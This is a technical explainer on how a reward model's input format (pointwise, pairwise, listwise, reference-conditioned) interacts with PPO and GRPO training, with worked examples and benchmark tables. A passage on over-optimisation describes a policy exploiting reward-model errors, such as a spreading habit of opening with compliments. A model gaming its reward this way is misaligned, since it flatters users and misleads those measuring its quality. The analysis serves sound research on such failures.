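# How the Input Format of Reward Models Affects Their Use in Reinforcement Learning

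## What a reward model reads and what training needs from its scores

A reward model scores the output of a language model. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. For some tasks, a simple program, which is one kind of verifier, can compute the score by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Most things people ask of a language model, such as advice, explanations and stories, have no answer key, so a reward model scores the responses instead.

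In each round of training, the trainer has the language model, called the policy, write several responses to a prompt. Each response is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. Each rollout receives a number based on the reward model's judgement of it. An update rule then changes the policy's parameters to make rollouts with high numbers more probable and those with low numbers less probable, and the trainer moves on to other prompts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the update rule GRPO, used groups of 64 rollouts and a training set of about 144,000 mathematics questions.

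The reward model in this loop can read one rollout at a time, two together, the whole group, or one rollout alongside a good answer from another source. Its input format is what it reads besides the prompt.

### Four input formats

Take the prompt "In one sentence, why does bread dough rise?" and a group of four rollouts:

- A: Yeast ferments the sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps.
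- B: Yeast gives off carbon dioxide as it feeds, and the dough holds the bubbles.
- C: The yeast makes gas, and the gas puffs up the dough.
- D: Flour swells when it gets warm.

| Format | What the model reads besides the prompt | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | A | A score for A, say 0.90 |
| Pairwise | A and D | A verdict that A is better, or a probability that it is |
| Listwise | A, B, C and D | A ranking, or a score for each of the four |
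| Reference-conditioned | C, and a reference output: "Carbon dioxide from fermenting yeast inflates the gluten network" | A score for C, say 0.86 |

In the pointwise format, the score of A cannot depend on the rest of the group, because the model's input contains no other response. But the model then needs a stable scale, because it has to give 0.90 to answers of one quality and 0.86 to slightly worse ones without comparing them directly. When A and D are in the same input, the model only has to pick one, but its verdict may depend on things unrelated to quality, such as which response comes first. For this reason, both *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a method that builds rewards out of rankings, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shuffle the order of the responses.

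The formats also differ in how many calls to the reward model they require. Scoring a group of 8 rollouts takes 8 pointwise calls, one listwise call, or 28 pairwise calls if every rollout is compared with every other. At 64 rollouts, the number of pairs rises to 2,016. Pairwise methods can use fewer comparisons, and they can convert the verdicts into one number per rollout in several ways.

The reference-conditioned format resembles the pairwise one because the reward model again receives two texts along with the prompt, but it scores only one of them, the rollout. The other is a reference output, an answer of known or presumed quality that might come from a textbook or a stronger model. If the second text is instead a model's response used as a point of comparison, with no presumption that it is right, it is an anchor, and the comparison is an ordinary pairwise one. Some reward models, such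 as POLAR, are trained with reference outputs in their input, while others receive them only at scoring time.

Papers do not use these names consistently. Liu and colleagues, who built the DeepSeek-GRM family of reward models, call a model pointwise if it gives each response a separate score, even when it reads several responses at once. If we classify models by their input instead, the same model is pointwise when given one response and listwise when given five.

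### Scalar and generative reward models

The form of a reward model's judgement is a separate choice from the form of its input. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise treats the form of the reward and the scoring scheme as two independent dimensions.

The final layer of an ordinary language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer with a small linear layer that outputs one number. In the usual design, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the new layer computes the score from the network's internal state at the last token of the response, when the network has processed the whole text. Scoring takes one pass, and the same text always gets the same score, so scoring it again adds no information.

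A generative reward model can still write text. Its prompt contains instructions for judging, and its output is often some reasoning followed by a verdict, from which a program extracts a letter or a number. DeepSeek-GRM gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 by default. This scale is coarse, so A, B and C above might well all receive an 8. But running the model several times does help here, because the written reasoning varies from run to run. Liu and colleagues add up the scores from several runs, so eight runs give a total between 8 and 80. Hybrid models write a critique and then pass it to a scalar output layer.

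### The format is not the loss

People often call a reward model pairwise because it was trained on pairs. The term then describes the training loss, and readers can infer little from it about what input the model takes when it scores.

The most common loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons that dates from 1952. Each item has a hidden strength r, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference:

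P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training data are pairs of responses in which a person preferred one. The scalar model scores each response in a separate pass, and the gap between the scores gives the probability that one beats the other. Equal scores give 50 per cent, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. The loss is −log P(preferred beats other), which falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. Only the loss compares the two responses, so the trained model is pointwise, meaning that it scores each response on its own.

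*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used comparisons between responses to train a reward model that read each response separately. Labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, and a ranking of 9 contains 36 pairs. The loss used all 36, but the reward model made only 9 passes, one for each response. Lambert describes a loss that computes the probability of the entire ranking at once (the Plackett-Luce model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are two responses). The reward model still reads one response at a time under this loss.

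Pointwise models can also be trained without comparisons. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two further losses for models that score single responses: cross-entropy when each response is labeled right or wrong, and squared error when it has a rating. Wang and colleagues train a generative model that reads two responses together, using the ordinary text-prediction loss on the letter that names the better response. Paired data can therefore be used to train either format, and pointwise models can be trained on several kinds of data. If two reward models differ in both input format and type of training data, comparing them cannot show which difference affected the results.

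The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The training data therefore doesn't determine how scores for a question about bread compare with scores for a question about tax law. Whether this matters depends on the update rule.

### From scores to updates

InstructGPT's developers used PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). With its drift penalty included, the quantity that training tries to make large is the average, over prompts x and rollouts y, of

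r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the rollout, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference policy, a frozen copy of the policy, usually from before reinforcement learning began. (The reference policy is unrelated to a reference output.) The logarithm is positive when the policy makes a rollout more likely than the reference policy does, and its average over the policy's rollouts is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The coefficient β controls the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.04, a rollout that has become a hundred times as likely loses about 0.18 from its score. Because the penalty is subtracted from the raw score, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, which makes it harder to compare reward models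 with different scales.

PPO updates the policy toward this goal in small steps. Each batch of rollouts comes from a slightly older copy of the policy, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability outside a range around its old value, such as 0.8 to 1.2 times that value. PPO also needs a baseline, an estimate of the policy's expected reward, to distinguish good outcomes from ordinary ones. A second network, the value model, learns to estimate this baseline and is typically about as large as the policy.

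GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, gets rid of the value model and lets the group be its own baseline. The advantage of rollout i, the signed weight with which training raises or lowers its probability, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Every token of the rollout receives the same advantage. The clipping remains, but the drift penalty is now part of the training loss instead of the reward, so it no longer affects the advantages.

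Suppose the four rollouts about bread receive the scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.20. The mean is 0.71 and the standard deviation is about 0.295, so the advantages are about 0.64 for A, 0.58 for B, 0.51 for C and −1.73 for D. The policy mostly learns from this group to stop giving answers like D, and learns only a slight preference for A over C.

If the reward model scores every rollout for this prompt 0.15 lower, the scores become 0.75, 0.73, 0.71 and 0.05. The mean also falls by 0.15, so the differences from the mean, the standard deviation and the advantages all stay the same. The same holds for any constant c, because (r_i + c) − (mean + c) = r_i − mean. GRPO therefore removes the offset that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined. *DeepSeekMath* makes much the same point, that the group-relative calculation fits reward models trained on comparisons between responses to the same question.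 Multiplying all the scores by a positive number also leaves the advantages unchanged, because it scales the differences from the mean and the standard deviation equally.

The constant has to be the same for every response in the group. If the reward model adds 0.05 to C alone for its cheerful tone, C then scores higher than A, and the bonus affects the update.

### What a useful score needs

The first requirement for scores under GRPO is that they rank the responses within a group correctly. If D outscores A, training makes the wrong explanation more likely. Preference accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model ranks the better response higher, measures this directly, but on the test's pairs rather than the policy's own rollouts. The scores don't have to be calibrated measures of quality or comparable between prompts.

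The advantages depend on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. Suppose another reward model ranks the four rollouts identically but spaces them evenly, at 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.00. The advantages are now about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training now suppresses C, a correct but plain explanation, instead of encouraging it. Preference accuracy stays the same because the ranking of every pair is unchanged.

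Wang and colleagues call the missing property margin awareness, which means that the difference between two scores should be proportional to the difference in quality. They prove that if the scores for a prompt are the true qualities multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, GRPO computes the same advantages as it would from the true qualities. This condition depends on true quality, which nobody can measure.

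Their experiments suggest that gaps matter. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference labels (the generative one was also trained on the labellers' written reasons), and the generative model ranked responses much better. Yet the policy trained with the probability of its verdict as the reward scored 31.4 per cent on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of win rates against a fixed opponent, compared with 30.5 for the policy trained with the scalar model. Their explanation is that once the generative model has written out its reasoning, the probability of its verdict is often about the same for a narrow win as for a clear one. This is plausible but probably incomplete, because leaving out the reasoning should restore the gaps, yet it raised the score only to 32.4. Leaving it out may also have made the verdicts worse, however.

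The scores within a group must also vary. If they are all equal, every score equals the group mean and the group provides no training signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens when a verifier gives only 1 or 0. With a success rate of p and G rollouts, the probability that all the scores are equal is p^G + (1 − p)^G. If a policy solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, this happens in about two out of three groups of 8. On Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 problems with measured solve rates, the expected share of such groups at that size is 44 per cent. These figures are for right-or-wrong rewards, but a generative reward model that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 can also give equal scores when the rollouts are of similar quality.

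Scalar scores rarely tie exactly, but GRPO can turn tiny differences between them into large advantages. If four equally good rollouts receive 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation, and the first and last get advantages of about 1.41 and −1.41. Their difference of 0.001 from the mean is very likely noise, yet it produces a larger advantage than A's gap from the group mean did in the bread example. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, adds a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability, but this damps the effect only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant. Dr. GRPO, a variant, drops the division, so small differences stay small. DAPO, another variant, keeps the division and discards groups whose scores are all the same.

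Without the division, a low spread of scores slows learning, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for the penalised objective given above for PPO. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs. Cutting this variance by a factor of a thousand makes the lower bound ten times as long. A reward model that ranks all outputs correctly can therefore train a policy more slowly than a far less accurate one, if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. The proofs assume exact gradients, and some also assume a much simplified policy, but the same pattern appeared in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The paper also shows that one reward model can give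 widely spread scores to one policy's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's. Spread therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, and testing the reward model alone cannot measure it.

The last requirement arises because the policy changes during training. It moves towards whatever raises the score, including the reward model's many mistakes. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6 per cent of the time. This may be close to the best such data allow, since the labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, but the score still disagreed with a person's choice in more than a quarter of comparisons. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

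The standard guard is the drift penalty, which keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. *DeepSeekMath* also tries retraining the reward model as the policy changes, on fresh rollouts mixed with 10 per cent of the older data, because the old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the new policy. Some recent work with GRPO removes the penalty. *AgentMath* does so to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which also trains on mathematics with tools, does so in a set-up where a rule-based verifier gives the reward. Removing the penalty is riskier with a learned reward model, which gives the policy a good deal more to exploit than a verifier that checks final answers.

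GRPO makes this worse in one respect, because adding a constant to every score in a group doesn't change the advantages. Suppose the reward model overrates answers that open with a compliment. While only some rollouts in a group have the compliment, those rollouts gain an advantage and the habit spreads. Once every rollout has it, they all get the same bonus, which cancels out. The differences between scores then no longer reflect the error, so they don't push the policy to drop the compliment.

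## Reward models that read one response at a time

The pointwise format suits reinforcement learning because it directly produces the one score per rollout that GRPO requires, and that score doesn't depend on the rest of the group. Compute grows only linearly with group size, and each call can start as soon as its rollout is complete.

To measure the saving, Song, Xie and colleagues (*IRPM*, 2026) built three reward models from the same 32-billion-parameter language model and preference data, and used each in the same reinforcement learning set-up.

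| Reward model | Hours to train it | Hours of reinforcement learning with it | Seconds of scoring per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry loss | 21 | 38 | 133 |
| Pairwise generative (RM-R1) | 60 | 108 | 560 |
| Pointwise generative (IRPM) | 82 | 47 | 210 |

The pointwise generative model took 129 hours in all, compared with 168 hours for the pairwise one, and the gap would widen if a developer used the same reward model for a second run. But the scalar model took only 59 hours, so better scores would have to justify choosing a pointwise generative model over a scalar one.

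### Ties and noisy scores

Reward models are somewhat less accurate when they score a response without the alternatives. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model only on single responses, then tested it on two responses at once without further training. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 84.3 to 87.0 per cent on RewardBench and from 78.7 to 81.9 on RM-Bench, which both test whether a reward model rates the better response higher. The 14-billion version gained 2.5 points on each. Since the weights were the same, the gains came from the change of input and the instructions that went with it.

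Ties are a more specific problem. The 32-billion-parameter IRPM judge can give any score from 0.0 to 10.0, but Song and colleagues found that it gave both responses the same score in 8.2 per cent of benchmark comparisons. Averaging eight scores per response cut ties to 0.47 per cent and raised average accuracy from 77.2 to 81.4 per cent. These figures count a tie as half right, so breaking ties can explain only about half of the gain, unless the tied pairs were easier than the others. The remaining gain must come from averaging out noise in scores that were not tied. Ties are probably more common in reinforcement learning than on benchmarks, because the rollouts in a group come from one policy and tend to resemble one another.

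A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. *CE-RM* (Hu, He, et al., 2026) uses half-point steps from 0 to 10 because, in early tests, steps of 0.1 often led to scores that the written evaluation did not support.

The score of a single response also varies from one run to the next. In the same study, a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote its own criteria before each evaluation gave scores with a variance of 1.42, or a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. When the model reused one set of criteria, the variance fell to 0.62, so more than half of the original variance came from changes in the criteria. GRPO cancels only the errors that a whole group shares, so if the judge scores one rollout by strict criteria and the next by lenient ones, the difference changes their advantages.

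### Training a pointwise judge on pairwise labels

Developers could teach a judge its scale with human ratings of single responses, but ratings cost more than preferences, and most public data sets contain preferences. The Bradley-Terry loss can train a scalar model to give pointwise scores using preference pairs, but it doesn't apply directly to a judge that writes its score as text. IRPM, PaTaRM and CE-RM instead train the judge with GRPO. Below, "judgement" means a critique and score that the judge writes during its own training, and "rollout" still means a response from the policy.

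IRPM starts from a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response:

1. The judge reads the chosen response alone and writes four judgements of it. It then does the same for the rejected response.
2. A judgement of the chosen response earns +1 if its score is above the rejected response's mean score, and −1 otherwise.
3. A judgement of the rejected response earns +1 if its score is below the chosen response's mean score, and −1 otherwise.
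4. GRPO computes advantages separately within each set of four and updates the judge.

Suppose the chosen response receives scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6, and the rejected one receives 8, 7, 6 and 5. The means are 7.5 and 6.5. The judgements that gave the chosen response 9, 8 and 7 earn +1 because those scores are above the rejected response's mean, and the one that gave it 6 earns −1. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages of about 0.58 and −1.73. Training then makes the critique that led to the chosen response's 6 less likely, along with the one that led to the rejected response's 8. This doesn't require a reference score out of ten for either response.

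The 9 earns no more than the 7 here, and that turns out to be important. Song and colleagues derived the method from the Bradley-Terry model by treating each score as a random draw. With G scores s for the chosen response and G scores t for the rejected one, the estimated probability that the chosen response wins is

P(chosen beats rejected) ≈ (1/G²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sigmoid(sᵢ − tⱼ)

The most literal reward for a judgement that gives the chosen response a score of sᵢ is the average of sigmoid(sᵢ − tⱼ) over the rejected response's scores tⱼ. In the example, the 9 would get about 0.89 and the 7 about 0.60. Training with this reward collapsed. The reward keeps rising as the scores move apart, even when they are already in the right order, and GRPO's normalisation amplifies the differences, so the scores moved towards the ends of the scale. Of the five rewards tested, the one that compared each score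 with the other response's mean score gave the best accuracy. That reward and a version using the median kept the scores steadiest.

The full method takes some account of how strong each preference is. It trains on about 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, all marked "better" or "much better" by annotators. For "much better" pairs, a judgement earns its +1 only if it clears the other side's mean by more than one point, a requirement that added 1.1 points of accuracy. With the same data and base model, average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench was 77.7 per cent for a pairwise judge, 77.1 for IRPM's pointwise judge and 71.6 for a scalar Bradley-Terry model. IRPM was 4.7 points behind the pairwise judge on RM-Bench but 3.5 ahead on JudgeBench.

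PaTaRM's preference-aware reward is similar to IRPM's. A judgement gets no reward if its score is on the wrong side of the other response's mean score, 1.2 if it is on the right side by up to two points, and 1.4 if by more. Jian and colleagues also tried a flat reward of 1.3 for any margin on the right side, and the 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy collapsed late in training. They argue that when the narrowest margin gets the full reward, nothing encourages the judge to keep a wider one, so the margin shrinks until noise can reverse the ranking.

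That is hard to reconcile with IRPM, where a flat reward worked well and a reward for wider gaps caused the collapse. The explanation may be that both final methods use the gap but stop rewarding it beyond a low limit. PaTaRM gives no extra reward past two points, and IRPM never requires a lead of more than one point. This is only a guess, because the two projects also used different data and prompts.

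Neither rule fixes the overall level of the scores, because lowering every score by a point leaves all the comparisons unchanged. Jian and colleagues tracked the average scores on RewardBench while the 8-billion-parameter judge trained. The average for chosen responses fell from 7.77 to 5.91 by step 112 and was back at 6.66 by step 160, while the average for rejected responses fell from 4.54 to 2.04. They reasonably present these figures as evidence that the judge does not widen the gap by inflating scores. But a 6 from a late checkpoint doesn't mean the same thing as a 6 from an early one. This doesn't affect GRPO as long as one frozen checkpoint scores the whole group, but a rule such as "discard anything below 6" would behave differently with each checkpoint.

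PaTaRM's other component is its rubrics. Each type of task has a fixed rubric, such as usefulness for chat or correctness and logic for mathematics, and the judge adds one to three criteria of its own after reading the prompt and the response. In one example, a user asks for an easy way to clean a showerhead. One answer recommended soaking it in vinegar, and the judge gave it 8.3 based on usefulness, simplicity and safety. Another recommended a brush, and the judge gave it 4.8 based on the same three criteria plus comprehensiveness, on which it scored 4. The ranking is reasonable, but the judge used different criteria for the two answers. The generated criteria also don't seem to add much on average. Accuracy on RewardBench peaked at 80.4 with the fixed rubrics alone and 81.4 with both kinds.

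CE-RM deals with the uneven criteria by having its judge write one set from the prompt alone and use it for every response. This adds one call per prompt. The judge may still adjust a score for something the criteria miss. Hu and colleagues first tested the idea on Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model, without training it. Compared with criteria written separately for each response, shared criteria raised accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt, 1.0 on one with four and 1.5 on one with six. They conclude that shared criteria help more as the number of responses grows, though the three benchmarks also differ in other ways. If the conclusion holds, shared criteria would be useful for GRPO, which scores a group of responses to each prompt.

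During training, the judge first writes four sets of criteria for each prompt. Under each set, it then writes two judgements of the chosen response and two of the rejected one, for a total of 20 texts per training pair. Each judgement gives a score, and its reward is the fraction of the other response's two scores, under the same criteria, that it correctly falls above (for the chosen response) or below (for the rejected one). The reward for a set of criteria is the fraction of its four score comparisons in which the chosen response scores higher, so criteria that produce wrong or inconsistent rankings become less likely. GRPO computes advantages separately for criteria, judgements of the chosen response and judgements of the rejected response.

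After the judge was trained on about 2,200 examples distilled from Qwen3-Max and 5,700 preference pairs, the variance of its repeated scores fell from 1.42 to 0.44 with fresh criteria and from 0.62 to 0.18 with fixed ones. Accuracy rose from 72.8 to 81.1 per cent over the same training, so the variance did not fall simply because the judge gave every response the same score.

### Policies trained with these judges

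Hu and colleagues ran the most informative test, because one of their comparison models differs from CE-RM mainly in where its criteria come from. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 250 steps on prompts from the Tulu 3 data set and tested it on Arena-Hard, where a strong language model judges answers to difficult user requests. These are the results with groups of eight rollouts:

| Reward model | Arena-Hard v0.1 | v2, hard prompts | v2, creative writing |
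|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B, a larger pointwise judge | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Control with separate criteria for each response | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

The confidence intervals for the three trained policies extend at most 2.4 points either way, so their advantage over the control is too large to be noise in the test. With groups of four, averaging four CE-RM scores per rollout gave 78.3, 17.6 and 48.0, about the same as doubling the group size with single scores. This fits the earlier evidence that noise in the scores hurts training. The jump in creative writing is large enough to raise a doubt, because a policy that had learned to please language-model judges in general would also do well on a test scored by a language model.

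PaTaRM's main tests, IFEval and InfoBench, are less vulnerable to that problem because IFEval uses a program to check whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit. InfoBench breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions. Jian and colleagues trained four policies with GRPO and compared their 8-billion-parameter judge with Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

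| Policy | IFEval: before | Skywork | PaTaRM | InfoBench: before | Skywork | PaTaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 40.1 | 46.7 | 49.2 | 66.7 | 78.7 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.5 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 87.8 | 89.2 |

PaTaRM is ahead in every row, but both reward models are pointwise, so the table can't be used to compare input formats. The models also differ in base model and training data. In addition, PaTaRM's prompt included an instruction-following rubric for judging whether the response covers every instruction and respects every constraint, which is very nearly what the two benchmarks measure. A scalar model has no comparable way to use written guidance. This may well be a real advantage of generative judges, but it is separate from any advantage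 due to better training on preferences.

A scalar Bradley-Terry model was trained from the same base model and on the same data as PaTaRM, but it was used only to pick the best of eight responses. When Qwen3-4B wrote the responses, those picked by the 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM won 20.0 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, and those picked by the Bradley-Terry model of the same size won 14.7 per cent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, both figures were 59.9 per cent.

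On the MATH-500 mathematics test, training with PaTaRM raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 72.2 to 78.0, slightly above the 76.4 it reached with a rule-based reward. Jian and colleagues stopped both runs at step 96 because of the cost, so the gap may reflect faster learning rather than a higher final score. A judge can give partial credit for a good attempt with a wrong answer, which would help a weak policy most early in training.

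Only Song and colleagues compared a pointwise judge, IRPM, with pairwise ones in policy training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the WebInstruct data set, and IRPM raised its accuracy on subsets of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 47.9 to 54.0 per cent. Accuracy was lower with the scalar model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and with RRM-32B, the pairwise judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*. RRM compared each rollout with four others, so a group of eight took 32 calls, while IRPM needed 8. The claim that IRPM beats RM-R1, the other pairwise judge, depends on averaging four IRPM scores per rollout, which raised accuracy to 56.6 per cent but took as many calls as RRM. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B as the policy, training with IRPM raised MMLU-Pro accuracy from 53.3 to 65.0 per cent, close to the 66.6 per cent that WebInstruct's developers had reached by training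 on known answers.

The pairwise judges were each trained on their own data, about 420,000 examples for RRM and 73,000 for RM-R1, so it is unclear how much the input format contributed to the results. The comparison does show that a pointwise judge can compete with good pairwise ones as a training signal.

### When pairwise losses beat pointwise regression

All three judges learn from pairs because pairs are what the data contain. Sometimes developers have numerical ratings and could train on either the ratings themselves or the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when the differences are provably better. Both options in their analysis produce a pointwise model f, which scores one response y to a prompt x, and only the loss changes:

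- Value regression minimises the average of (f(x, y) − r)², where r is the observed rating.
- Value difference regression minimises the average of ((f(x, y) − f(x, y′)) − (r − r′))² over pairs of responses to the same prompt.

Their main assumption is that the true reward has two parts, r\*(x, y) = f\*(x, y) + b\*(x). The model can represent f\*, which depends on the response, while b\* can be any function of the prompt alone. For example, raters might score every answer about tax law two points lower than an equally good answer about bread. This offset cancels in r − r′, but value regression has to fit it, and if the model isn't flexible enough, fitting it distorts the estimate of f\*.

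When f comes from a finite set of candidate functions, the guaranteed bounds on the error in scores relative to the prompt's average are as follows, leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor:

value regression: ε + (F² + F·R)/Nₓ + σ²/N

value difference regression: F²/Nₓ + (σ² + F·R)/N

Here Nₓ is the number of prompts, N the total number of ratings, σ² a bound on their noise variance, R the largest possible rating and F the largest value any candidate function takes. The term ε is the squared error of the best candidate, which may come entirely from b\*. More data doesn't remove ε from the first bound, and the second bound doesn't contain it. In the second bound, the F·R term also shrinks with the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, so extra responses to the same prompt help more. Lee and colleagues give an example in which value regression picks worse responses than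 the best available, while difference regression picks perfectly with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast as prompts are added.

For linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features, neither loss is always better. Differences still remove the offset, but they can be noisier. If nearly all sampled responses to a prompt are alike, their differences contain little information about what makes a response good, whereas absolute ratings can still be compared across prompts. In a simulation with 200 contexts and 8 actions in each, value regression did better in every run when there was no offset, and difference regression overtook it as the offset grew.

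They also tested both losses on language-model data. They sampled 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, rated them with three existing reward models, and trained linear scorers on a frozen model's internal representations. For all three sets of ratings, scorers trained with difference regression chose better responses than those trained with the other loss when the training data had at least 64 responses per prompt. With 512 responses per prompt, difference regression reduced the shortfall from the best choice by 9.7 to 24.0 per cent.

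For each prompt, the squared-difference loss over all pairs equals twice the sample variance of the model's errors, so an error that is the same for every response does not affect the loss. GRPO removes the same errors when it subtracts the group's mean. If a reward model is used only to rank rollouts within a group and measure the gaps between their scores, a loss that also trains it to predict each prompt's overall score level teaches it information that GRPO discards. This argument is weaker for uses that compare scores across prompts, such as choosing which prompts to train on.

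This may not apply to an ordinary reward model. Preference data usually contain two responses per prompt, far fewer than the 64 at which differences consistently did better, and Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley-Terry loss, which most developers use, to future work. Their guarantees about the chosen responses also hold only if the training data cover the kind of response that the optimised policy produces. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the data by design, and a pairwise loss does not protect against errors in the scores of responses unlike any in the training set.

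## Turning comparisons between responses into rewards

A pairwise judge gives a verdict on two responses, but GRPO needs one number for each rollout. The trainer therefore has to choose which responses to compare and how to combine the verdicts. These choices determine the number of judge calls and what the final number measures.

### Five conversions

The simplest method compares every rollout with the policy's greedy response, which the policy generates by always choosing the most probable next token. The judge reads both responses, writes out its reasoning, and names the better one. The reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the token naming the rollout. Wang and colleagues used this method as the baseline for RRC.

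RRC itself keeps only the verdicts. In its all-pairs version, the judge compares every rollout with every other rollout in the group, and wins become rewards:

r_i = α · (number of rollouts that i beats)

If the judge ranks the four bread answers in the order A, B, C, D, they have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. GRPO's normalisation cancels the constant α when win counts are the only reward. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that results got worse with α above 1. This is probably because their reasoning policies also earned 1 point for correct formatting, which would count for little next to large win rewards.

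RRC's other version compares each rollout with a fixed set of anchors, which are responses the reference policy generates for each prompt before training. The rollout's reward is α times the number of anchors it beats.

Comparing each rollout with a single reference rollout, called the pivot, takes less compute. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as part of RLLM, a training recipe from Meta's FAIR laboratory that uses language models as judges. The trainer picks the pivot at random, and the judge compares it with each of the other rollouts in both orders, scoring both responses from 0 to 10 each time. The reward for each of the other rollouts is the average of its two scores, and the pivot's reward is the average of its scores over all the comparisons. RLLM can also compare every pair in both orders and average each rollout's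 scores.

A listwise judge reads the whole group of rollouts in one call and writes a score for each, so the trainer does not need to convert comparisons into rewards.

| Method | Calls for m rollouts | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring, for comparison | m | 8 | 64 |
| Greedy response, one order | m | 8 | 64 |
| Pivot, both orders | 2(m − 1) | 14 | 126 |
| All pairs, one order | m(m − 1)/2 | 28 | 2,016 |
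| All pairs, both orders | m(m − 1) | 56 | 4,032 |
| Eight fixed anchors, one order | 8m | 64 | 512 |
| One listwise call | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Using anchors takes fewer calls than comparing all pairs only if a group of m rollouts has fewer than (m − 1)/2 anchors, which means at most three for a group of eight. Wang and colleagues present anchors as the way to save calls, but their main experiments use eight anchors for eight rollouts. This takes 64 calls, while comparing all pairs takes 28.

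The measured training times don't match the call counts, however. With 8-billion-parameter judges, training took 10.6 hours with anchors and 13.2 hours with all pairs. One possible reason is that an anchor comparison can start as soon as its rollout is complete, while a comparison between two rollouts has to wait for both. Wang and colleagues also ran eight copies of the judge in parallel and overlapped scoring with policy updates, so scoring added much less to the training time. Repeating every comparison eight times added only 1.2 hours to the anchor run and 2.0 hours to the all-pairs run.

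### Position bias and cycles

Shuffling the two responses, as RRC does, guards against position bias, which is a judge's tendency to favour the response in a particular position in the prompt. Aggarwal and colleagues have the judge compare each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

If the judge is a small purpose-built network, developers can remove the bias by design. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, did this for a system that generates driving videos, in which a reward model compares image crops of the same vehicle. The network computes one value for each order, s₁₂ and s₂₁, and the probability that the first crop is better is

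P(1 beats 2) = sigmoid((s₁₂ − s₂₁) / 2)

Swapping the crops changes the sign of the difference, so the two probabilities always add up to 1.

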